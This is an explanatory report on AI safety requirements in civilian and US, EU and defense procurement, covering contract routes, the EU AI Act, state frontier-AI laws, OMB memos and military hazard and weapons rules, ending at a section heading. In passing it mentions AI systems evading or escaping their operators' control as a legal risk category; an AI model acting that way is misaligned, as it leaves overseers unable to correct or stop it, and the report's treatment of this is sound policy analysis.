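# Safety Requirements for AI in Civilian and Defense Procurement

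## How AI is bought, and where safety requirements come from

Procurement is how an organization chooses, contracts for and accepts goods and services from outside suppliers. In the procurement of artificial intelligence (AI), a safety requirement is anything a law, policy or contract obliges the seller or buyer to do or show so that the system does not cause unacceptable harm. It may concern the product (a model must decline certain requests), the evidence (the seller must hand over test results) or the buyer's conduct (a person must review each decision).

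Companies, civilian agencies and armed forces now buy many of the same AI systems, which is unusual for military technology. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) points out that national security needs and federal money drove the development of much of the earlier equipment, whereas commercial industry pays for most AI and develops it for civilian uses. The most capable general-purpose models come from a few companies known as frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (also called the Pentagon and, since September 2025, the Department of War) made agreements with these four worth up to $800 million in total, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026).

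Suppose a lab sells one language model to three buyers. A hospital uses it to summarize patients' records and suggest diagnoses. A benefits agency uses it to sort disability claims. A military command uses it to search intelligence reports and propose targets. The software may be identical, but the applicable rules, the contract and the errors that matter most are different for each buyer.

### What buyers mean by "safety"

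For the hospital, safety mostly means avoiding harm to patients and staff, such as harm from a missed drug interaction. The benefits agency has a similar concern, since its errors can leave people without income. Vendors also worry about customers misusing the model, for example by seeking help with fraud or a weapon, which can happen even when the model works exactly as designed.

A military command often first considers whether a system will work reliably in a mission, with poor data, broken communications and an enemy trying to deceive it. Toh and Ayoub cite autonomous drones that US start-ups sent to Ukraine. The drones made frequent errors, and fairly basic electronic jamming defeated them. In war, an unreliable system also physically endangers civilians and a country's own forces. Toh and Ayoub warn that AI errors can lead a military to mistake civilians for targets and overlook real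 threats, and that operators who are supposed to check the machine's recommendations may defer to them instead.

All three buyers also have reason to care about loss of human control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it in time. The risk depends heavily on what the system can do on its own. Operators have time to intervene when a model drafts a letter, but they may not when it steers a drone.

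US purchasing rules already use one word for two of these meanings. Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten text of the government's main purchasing regulation, covers quality assurance and defines an item as "critical" if its failure is likely to endanger the people who use, maintain or depend on it, or to prevent a vital agency mission. Either danger calls for stricter quality standards. The definition does not rank the two, which matters when protecting people conflicts with completing the mission.

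For example, labs train models to refuse detailed questions about making a pathogen more dangerous. For the hospital, this refusal is a safeguard, a technical measure that limits harmful behavior or misuse, and it rarely interferes with care. A military command preparing defenses against biological attack may have a legitimate reason to ask the same question, and it would see the refusal as a product defect. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy states what a vendor's customers may not do with its model. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Jessica Tillipman (2026) interprets the memo's wording as covering both contract terms and refusals built into the model.

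Remote control by the vendor also has both benefits and risks. A lab that hosts its own model can correct a flaw or cut off an abusive customer, which most civilian buyers would welcome. A commander may see the same power as a way for a supplier to disable equipment during an operation. Civilian buyers do not always support the vendor's safeguards either. Tillipman reports that by March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a vendor's discretionary policies.

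### Four layers of requirements

The first source of safety requirements is law. Statutes, constitutional rights and binding regulations apply whatever the buyer and seller agree. For instance, the US Constitution's limits on searches bind the government when it analyzes Americans' data with AI, even if they aren't in the contract. But laws are hard to change and usually general, and many laws on surveillance or war predate language models. Someone has to decide how they apply, and in a military setting that is usually the government itself.

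Agency policy ranks below law and consists of the directives, memos and guidance that an agency issues to its own staff. Leaders can change it without a legislative vote. It ordinarily binds officials, so it applies to a vendor only when an official turns it into a contract term or a condition of sale. The Department of Defense adopted principles for responsible AI in 2020, and in 2021 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys from technology companies, turned them into guidelines with worksheets for vendors to complete. Toh and Ayoub report that a 2022 review by the unit found that vendors tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked. They also report that the department lacked the staff and tools to check, that it depended on vendors to monitor themselves, and that the unit took the guidelines off its website in 2025.

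Contract terms can be much more exact than law or policy. They can set a maximum error rate, require a test or forbid a use. They can also remove a vendor's limits. An "any lawful use" term, for example, lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, whatever the vendor's usage policy says. But a contract binds only the parties that sign it, and enforcement comes late. Tillipman explains that under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disagrees with the government must typically keep working and seek a remedy afterward, usually money.

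The last layer consists of the trained refusals, input and output filters, and usage monitoring that the vendor builds into the model and the service around it. These measures can stop an act before it happens. How long they last depends on who runs the system. A vendor that hosts the model can update its filters and watch for violations, while a vendor whose model runs on a customer's closed network may see very little of how it is used. Tillipman argues that enforcement of military AI agreements depends in practice on the technical controls a vendor can maintain after deployment. If a filter blocks something that the contract allows, it is unclear whether the filter or the contract prevails.

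### The main buying routes in the United States

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal contracts, civilian and military. In an ordinary FAR purchase, the buyer specifies what it wants and has strong rights to check what it gets. One standard clause, *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996), lets the government inspect and test supplies wherever and whenever practicable, including during manufacture. The contractor must keep records of its own inspections and make them available. Other clauses cover services, which matter for AI because many vendors run their models as online services.

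The right to test is most useful to a buyer that has already decided what counts as a failure. The government may reject supplies that are defective in material or workmanship, or that do not meet the contract's requirements. If a test reveals a high error rate but the contract sets no maximum, the government has a weaker case for rejection.

Commercial purchases follow a lighter version of the FAR. Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul* requires agencies to buy commercial products and services when these meet their needs. For products, the government relies as far as practicable on the seller's existing quality checks before delivery. For services, it relies on the contractor to do all the testing needed before delivery. It acquires only the technical data that the public customarily receives, and generally may not require a software vendor to supply more. For a language model, this probably means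 published documentation, but not training data or unreleased test results. An agency can still test the product before accepting it and can negotiate for more information, but the vendor does not have to provide it.

Nearly all federal agencies had adopted the rewritten FAR text before the government published Part 12 as a formal proposed rule on September 18, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Defense contracting officers have used the rewritten Part 12 since February 1, 2026, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*. They may also treat goods from "nontraditional" defense contractors as commercial even when they do not meet the usual definition.

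The military has used commercial procedures to buy some specialized AI. Toh and Ayoub's examples include autonomous naval drones from Anduril and licenses for Palantir's Maven Smart System, a battlefield data and targeting platform. They object mainly that civilian prices are a poor guide, since few civilian products handle classified information or carry weapons. Commercial testing has a similar limitation, because a company's quality checks reflect what its ordinary customers need, and few of them need a product that works under enemy jamming.

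The third route, the "other transaction" (OT) agreement, is outside the FAR. Congress first allowed these agreements in 1989 for defense research and later extended them to prototypes and production. The parties negotiate terms from a "blank sheet of paper", according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Defense Department spending through OT agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, and in 2025 the administration told the department to prefer them.

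In an OT agreement, the buyer has whatever rights to tests and data it negotiates. The FAR's inspection clauses do not apply by default, and the usual statutes on patents and technical data do not either, according to Mondaq's *DoD Issues New Other Transactions Guide With More Flexible Terms*. A determined buyer could use this freedom to get more than a commercial purchase would offer, such as joint testing or access to unreleased results, but a hurried buyer could end up with less.

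A prototype agreement's definition of success is an obvious place to put a safety test. The agreement must define successful completion because success allows the department to award production work to the same company without a new competition. According to MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions*, an official can find that a project met its key technical goals, met its agreed metrics, or achieved a particularly favorable or unexpected result. A safety threshold among the metrics can therefore affect whether the company gets production work, but the third option appears to let an official declare success even if the project misses the threshold.

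Some programs return to FAR contracts after the prototype. GAO looked at 18 weapon programs that had used prototype OT agreements and found that 10 planned to switch to standard contracts for production, partly to see more of the contractors' costs. The sample covered missile defense, long-range weapons and space systems, so it is only a rough guide to how the department will buy language models.

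One argument for the looser routes is that a buyer that insists on extensive data and testing may lose suppliers it wants. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they liked the Department of Defense as a customer despite its traditional contract rules, but preferred agreements that were flexible, negotiated and quick. That evidence predates the 2025 agreements with the frontier labs, and it concerns what attracts companies, not how safe their products are.

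A model can also reach the government inside another company's product. In July 2025 Anthropic received a two-year prototype OT agreement worth up to $200 million. Separately, its model Claude ran on classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Washington Post reported that Claude, used through Maven, proposed targets in the US campaign in Iran. Tillipman notes that when a model is supplied through an integrator, the company that combines the parts, some of the important terms may be in a private agreement between that company and the developer. The government's access to the developer's test results may then depend on what the integrator obtained.

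### Evidence and permission to operate

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. A high benchmark score can be part of that evidence, but a hospital buying a model also needs a reason to believe that the score predicts how the model will handle its own patients' records.

Defense organizations measure a system's performance and safety through test and evaluation (T&E). Testers first examine the system during development and later try it under realistic operating conditions. The later stage can expose problems that separate checks of each component miss. Toh and Ayoub report that in an exercise off California, the US Navy struggled to coordinate drone boats from one company that ran another company's autonomy software, and it paused operations for safety. The two contractors' systems did not work together properly,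 a problem that Anduril, the software supplier, said it later fixed.

An authorization to operate (ATO) is an official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running a system on a government network. It does not establish that the system is accurate, so the benefits agency's model could have an ATO and still misjudge disability claims.

### Where each buyer's requirements arise

The table applies the four layers to the three buyers, assuming that the hospital is private and so buys outside the federal routes.

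| Layer | Hospital | Benefits agency | Military command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Patient privacy and malpractice law; medical device law for some uses | Due process, privacy and benefits law | Law of war; limits on surveillance |
| Policy | The hospital's own clinical and computing rules | Government-wide rules for civilian AI | Defense directives on weapons and testing |
| Contract | Terms negotiated with the vendor | Usually commercial purchase terms | Often an OT agreement or an integrator's contract |
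| Model | The vendor's standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the agency asks for changes | Safeguards that the vendor may adapt for military use |

The law affects the hospital most directly, because an injured patient can sue. Many of the benefits agency's requirements come from policy. Its claims system may count as high-impact AI, the US civilian category for AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. The command's system will often be a national security system, a legal category exempt from many civilian rules. The law of war still governs what the commander does with a proposed target, but it sets no error rate for the software that proposed it, so any required error rate has to come from defense policy or the contract.

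## What civilian rules require, and where they exempt defense

Civilian law rarely sets a maximum error rate for AI either. Most of it requires the developer or buyer to identify what could go wrong, reduce the risk and keep a record. The European Union makes many of these duties conditions of sale. The United States sets few such conditions and places more of the duties on the agencies that use AI.

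### Selling AI in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and fewer on the "deployer", the organization that uses the system. If a French hospital licensed a diagnostic tool, the vendor would be the provider and the hospital the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the current law, shows that the Act also covers foreign companies that sell into the EU.

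The Act's most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit, law enforcement or deciding who may receive public benefits. Others are part of products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because a caseworker could paste a benefits claim into it, but an agency that repurposes a chatbot to decide claims can take on the provider's duties.

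Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must identify foreseeable harms, including harms from predictable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must use training and test data that represent the people the system will affect, and write technical documentation that lets a regulator check its work. The system must record events automatically, and its design must allow a person to understand and override its output and to stop the system. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must reach an "appropriate" level. The Act doesn't define that level, but the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions.

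The provider then carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. Providers assess most stand-alone systems themselves, while independent organizations called notified bodies assess many medical devices and some biometric systems. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents. It must also repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The main benefit for the hospital is that much of the evidence would exist before it began negotiating a contract.

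These high-risk requirements do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision and assessment. Without standards, a vendor had no agreed way to show that its accuracy was "appropriate". Until the new dates, a hospital has to rely on medical device law and whatever evidence it obtains through its contract.

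The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which include the models behind most chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Providers must document each model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must do more for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. They must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU's AI Office gained powers to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. A frontier lab selling in Europe must therefore by law test its most capable models, but it doesn't need a regulator's approval to release them.

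The European Union's July amendment also made some safeguards a condition of sale. From December 2, 2026, a provider may not market a system that foreseeably generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has adequate measures to prevent this. The preamble lists refusal training, output controls and abuse detection among the possible measures. Removing all such protections from a civilian image generator could make it illegal to sell.

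### Selling AI in the United States

No US statute requires a general-purpose model to pass a safety test before commercial sale. Some uses have their own rules; for instance, the Food and Drug Administration reviews certain medical software before companies may market it. But a lab can sell a hospital a model that summarizes records without showing any regulator a test result, and labs largely follow their own policies when they evaluate models before release.

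Three states have enacted the closest thing to a general safety law. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template.

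All three laws cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A lab that trains a highly capable model with less computing power can fall outside the laws. California has partly anticipated this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

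A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what protections it applies, how it weighs these before release and how it uses outside assessors. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and penalties.

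| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
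| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Annual |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, also delays the duty to publish a framework until 2028. DLA Piper's client alert, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), mentions a later start only for the audits.

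AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. A model that gave hospital patients wrong doses one at a time would not qualify, however many it harmed in total. The published reports are therefore more useful to a hospital for assessing the risk of rare disasters than for learning how often the model misreads a chart.

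The laws also leave the content of the framework to the company. A developer must describe its danger thresholds, but no state sets them or forbids the release of a model that exceeds them. The developer may loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but includes no safety evidence.

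The law firm Akerman criticized California and New York for lacking a clear way to check that developers follow their own frameworks. Illinois tries to solve this by requiring an annual audit. Under the Senate-passed text, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor must see unredacted versions of the published documents. But the company can redact the report before sending it to the state, and DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the full version. The audit measures compliance with the company's own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

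Some legislators want to go further. According to DLA Piper, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license independent auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

### What US civilian agencies must do

The benefits agency must meet more requirements than the hospital. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21, its main policy on agencies' use of AI. The memo sets minimum practices for high-impact AI. These practices apply if the agency's model recommends which disability claims to deny and officials rely mainly on that recommendation.

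The agency must first test the model in a setting that resembles its real use, and plan how to reduce the risks. Vendors often withhold code and training data, as commercial purchasing rules usually allow. When they do, the memo directs the agency to use other methods, such as querying the service and studying the answers. In the disability example, staff could run old claims with known outcomes through the model and compare error rates for different conditions.

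The agency must also complete an impact assessment before deployment, covering the model's purpose, expected benefits and costs, the quality of its data and its likely effects on the public. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official accepts the remaining risk in writing. Once the model is in use, the agency must monitor it for declining performance and unexpected harm, train the people who operate it and give them ways to intervene. It must also give claimants access to human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and seek feedback from users and the public.

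Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put these practices in place. After that date, they were supposed to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply, unless an official had waived a requirement. M-25-21 sets no minimum accuracy, so two agencies could follow every step and accept very different error rates. Most of the public evidence of compliance comes from the agencies' own compliance plans and annual lists of their AI uses. These lists can show which uses an agency considers high-impact, but not how good its tests were. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish them.

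A companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, applies to AI contracts from solicitations issued since about October 1, 2025. Contracts must bar vendors from using nonpublic agency data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also seek terms that make it easier to change vendors, such as the right to take their data. For high-impact uses, the contract must let the agency carry out the practices in M-25-21, including regular monitoring. The benefits agency could use this rule to insist on notice before the vendor changes the model, since an update could invalidate the agency's tests. The memo generally does not cover common commercial products with built-in AI features, such as word processors.

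The third memo, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, concerns political bias in large language models. It carries out a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two "Unbiased AI Principles". Models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should not favor ideological views unless the user asks for them. Agencies must write these principles into contracts for language models and obtain at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, basic model documentation, user guidance and a way to report biased output. Under the order, agencies must also charge a vendor for the cost of removing its model if they end the contract because the vendor broke the principles.

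M-26-04 gives the benefits agency some useful safety information, although that isn't its main aim. Documentation about a model's training and known limitations can help the agency design its own tests. But a model could satisfy both principles and still misjudge disability claims. The General Services Administration's draft AI clause would put some of the same ideas into standard contract language.

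In January 2026, OMB memorandum M-26-05 withdrew a related security requirement for software vendors to attest to their secure development practices using a standard form. Agencies may still ask for the attestation, but each now decides what evidence of security it needs.

These memos apply to vendors only through contracts, whereas the European rules will apply to the product itself, whether or not a buyer asks. One advantage of the American approach is that the agency tests the model on the agency's own claims, which a vendor cannot easily do in advance. But the approach depends on staff who can design a good test and have the authority to reject the product.

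### Where the rules exempt defense

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, excludes AI systems insofar as someone sells, supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity, so it covers private contractors as well as armed forces. It also covers systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes.

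The words "in so far" make the exclusion depend on purpose, so a product can be exempt for some uses and not for others. Police work does not count as defense, and police systems stay under the Act unless their purpose is national security. A defense ministry's tool for hiring civilian office staff is a harder case, because its user is a military body but its purpose is ordinary employment.

Recital 24, a passage in the Act's preamble that guides its interpretation, covers dual-use systems. According to the text reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, the Act does not apply to a system sold for civilian purposes when someone uses it for military ones, even without modifying it. But a provider that sells a system for both purposes must comply with the Act. If a military system later moves to civilian use, even temporarily, the organization using it must make sure it complies.

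Article 2(3) excludes AI "systems" but does not mention models. Other paragraphs of the same article, on scientific research and on development before sale, exclude "AI systems or AI models". The difference suggests that a lab keeps its duties for a general-purpose model even if some of its customers are military. The position is less clear for a model supplied only to armed forces, because Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security, and a vendor could argue that this protection covers its model.

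In the United States, M-25-21 and M-25-22 do not cover AI that is part of a national security system. Congress defined the term in section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code. It includes any information system that an agency or its contractor uses for one of these:

- intelligence activities
- cryptologic activities (making and breaking codes) related to national security
- command and control of military forces
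- equipment that is an integral part of a weapon
- work critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions

The "critical to missions" category leaves out routine administrative and business systems, such as payroll, logistics and personnel management, so M-25-21 does not exempt the Department of Defense as a whole. But any system qualifies as a national security system if classification procedures protect it at all times. An AI tool that screens applicants for civilian jobs should therefore normally follow the minimum practices on an unclassified Pentagon network, but would be exempt on a classified one. M-26-04 is less categorical, because the executive order behind it calls for exceptions for national security systems "as appropriate".

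The three state laws instead exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. This covers a federal benefits agency as well as the military. A developer's framework therefore need not address the risk that a commander will lawfully use the developer's model to plan an attack that kills more than 50 people. Without the exclusion, a state could treat some ordinary military operations as catastrophes that the developer had to prevent.

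The exclusion does not remove a military model from the state laws altogether. If a model escapes its operators' control during a lawful operation and injures someone, then on a plain reading of the laws, the developer would still have to report it. The escape is hard to call a government activity, and the laws list loss of control that causes death or injury as a critical safety incident without reference to catastrophic risk.

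California's second exemption is that SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. If a defense contract forbids the developer to disclose incidents, the developer does not have to report them under SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no similar clause, and neither do the main provisions of the bill that the Illinois Senate passed. In those states, a developer would have to rely on the general rule that federal law, including the law on classified information, overrides conflicting state law.

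### One model, civilian and military customers

Suppose a lab trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and sells it in Europe and all three states. It must evaluate the model under the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, publish a framework and release a transparency report. A military command that buys the model can read the published results. The command therefore gets some assurance from civilian law at this stage, even though it is exempt from most of that law.

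The rules diverge when customers build the model into their own systems. The benefits agency must test its claims tool and assess its impact. A European hospital's diagnostic product will eventually need a conformity assessment if it qualifies as high-risk. The command's targeting tool is a national security system, so none of the OMB practices apply. The high-risk rules would not cover a European army's use of the tool either.

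Next, the lab fine-tunes the command's version of the model to refuse fewer requests about weapons. The earlier civilian test results no longer fully describe this version, because fine-tuning changed behavior that some of the tests measured. All three state laws require a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and supplying one to a military customer appears to count as deployment. But the developer decides whether a modification is substantial, using the method described in its own framework, and may redact the report to protect US national security. A civilian buyer might therefore learn little about the military version, or not learn that it exists.

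Incident reporting raises another problem when an integrator stands between the developer and the military, as Palantir did with Claude in its Maven system. California's exception covers contracts between the federal government and a frontier developer. It does not obviously cover a private contract between the developer and an integrator, so the developer might still have to report an incident to California. But the developer may not know that an incident happened, because the model runs on a classified network it cannot monitor.

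The lab might later offer the military version to a European border agency for civilian work. The AI Act's exclusion would then no longer apply, and the system would have to meet the same requirements as any other product with that purpose. Compliance could be expensive if nobody had kept the necessary records during development. A company that expects to sell to both markets therefore has a reason to document its military work to civilian standards from the start, though no law requires this while the system remains purely military.

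### Arguments for and against the exemptions

The EU justifies exempting defense partly on constitutional grounds. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces the EU's text, which cites the treaty provision that reserves national security to member states and argues that international law is a more appropriate framework for military AI. The division between federal and state power in the United States provides a similar reason, since a state regulator has little authority over how the federal government conducts a war.

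Many civilian requirements would suit military work poorly. A benefits agency can offer claimants an appeal, but a military command cannot offer one to an enemy ship's crew before firing on them. If the military published a list of its AI uses or a model's error rates, an opponent could use that information to choose where to attack. Some military systems are meant to injure people, so a rule that treats every foreseeable injury as a defect would make little sense for those systems.

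Critics, including the civil liberties coalition European Digital Rights, object that the EU exclusion is too broad. National security covers much more than combat. Intelligence services use AI to analyze information about ordinary residents, who may have more in common with the disability claimants than with enemy soldiers. The US definition has a similar problem, since "intelligence activities" includes such analysis. An agency also usually makes the first judgment about whether its own system is exempt, and it can avoid public obligations by deciding that it is.

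The need for secrecy justifies only part of the exemptions. It is a good reason to withhold a test report from the public, but a military can still test a model in secret, have an independent official review the results and record who accepted the risk. Civilian rules already separate confidentiality from oversight to some extent. California, for example, requires developers to file incident reports but keeps those reports out of public records.

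The appeal to international law is also incomplete. The law of war requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions, but it does not specify how vendors should document their data or how many tests a model must pass. The constitutional argument is stronger, but it only justifies leaving the regulation of military AI to national governments and defense ministries. Whether people are adequately protected then depends on the rules those bodies adopt.

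## What defense rules require in the United States, Britain and NATO

The US Department of Defense has detailed safety rules for weapons and fewer for software that only advises people. An armed drone may need a hazard analysis, a legal review, realistic testing and senior officials' approval. A chatbot that summarizes the drone unit's reports may need only an authorization to operate, although some general principles also apply to it.

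### Grading hazards with MIL-STD-882E

US Defense Department engineers use a standard called MIL-STD-882E, issued in 2012, to find ways a system could cause unintended harm and to reduce the risk. Department policy tells program offices to use the standard's method, and contractors must follow the standard when their contract cites it. The standard calls accidental death, injury, property loss or environmental damage a "mishap". This would include damage from a missile exploding in storage, but not the destruction of the missile's intended target.

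Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability. A "catastrophic" mishap could kill someone, disable a person totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. A "critical" one could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in the hospital, or cost at least $1 million. The grid below combines the two ratings into a risk level.

| Chance during an item's service life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
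|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The numbers are the standard's suggested values, and a program may set its own. The risk level determines who may accept the risk. A program manager can accept a Medium or Low risk. A Serious risk requires acceptance by a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, and a High risk requires acceptance by the top acquisition official of the service or agency. A representative of the system's users must also agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

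Suppose the Army buys a gun that protects a base from small drones. An AI model identifies drones in camera images and fires the gun automatically, while a soldier watches and can stop it from firing. One hazard is that the model mistakes a friendly helicopter for a drone. People could die, so the severity is catastrophic. Engineers estimate from trials and simulations that each gun has a 1 in 200 chance of shooting a helicopter during its service life. That probability is classed as "occasional", so the risk is High, and only the Army's top acquisition official may accept it.

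The program must then look for ways to reduce the risk. The standard ranks designing the hazard out first, then engineered safety devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. Telling the soldier to watch more carefully is therefore among the weakest options. The engineers instead add a device that blocks firing whenever it receives a helicopter's identification signal, which lowers their estimate to 1 in 20,000. The risk is now Serious, so a program executive officer can accept it. It would fall to Medium only if the estimate dropped below 1 in a million.

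Such low probabilities are hard to demonstrate. With testing alone, engineers would need about 60,000 simulated service lives without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance of failure during a service life was below 1 in 20,000, and the simulations would have to resemble real conditions.

Because engineers cannot estimate software failure rates reliably, the standard replaces probability with the amount of control the software has. This and the severity of the possible harm determine how closely engineers must examine the software. If it can cause a death before anyone has time to intervene, they must analyze its requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. If it only informs an operator's decision, they must still do the tests but may skip the analysis of design and code. When engineers leave out required work, the standard assigns a default risk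 level, which for the gun would be High.

This approach suits modern AI poorly. Reading a neural network's code reveals little about its behavior, which comes mostly from millions or billions of numbers learned from data. A commercial vendor may also refuse to share the design. The lighter treatment of advisory software assumes that operators judge its advice for themselves, but Toh and Ayoub warn that they may simply defer to it.

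### Legal review and Directive 3000.09

A separate department policy requires lawyers to review a weapon before the military acquires it. They check whether any specific rule of law bans it, whether its design causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning its users cannot aim it at a lawful target. Many other countries have a similar duty under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but the United States has not ratified that protocol.

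The legal review considers the weapon's normal intended use and does not approve any particular strike. If the weapon uses AI, the lawyers also depend heavily on test results, because they cannot tell from a written description whether a model confuses ambulances with military trucks. A later software update could undermine their conclusion.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, adopted in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

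The directive's best-known rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that the rule does not require manual control. A person could assess an area, decide to send a weapon there and then let it operate autonomously.

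Other parts of the directive are easier to test. A weapon must:

- work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts to it
- complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for input
- be robust enough to minimize failures that could lead to unintended attacks
- show trained operators its status clearly, and give them clear ways to turn it on and off

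If machine learning changes how the weapon operates after testing, the program must test it again.

Many autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the department's under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve a system before formal development. The vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment must then approve it before the military can use it. The directive exempts some weapons, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against fast attacks. The drone-defense gun would probably be exempt, but it would still have to meet the testing and design requirements.

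The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline was September 3, 2026, but no new edition appears to be public. The order requires the update to respect the chain of command and support the "deliberate adoption" of AI, but does not specify how much human judgment the new text should require. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions have a gap, because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and calls for an update.

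### Ethical principles and the Responsible AI toolkit

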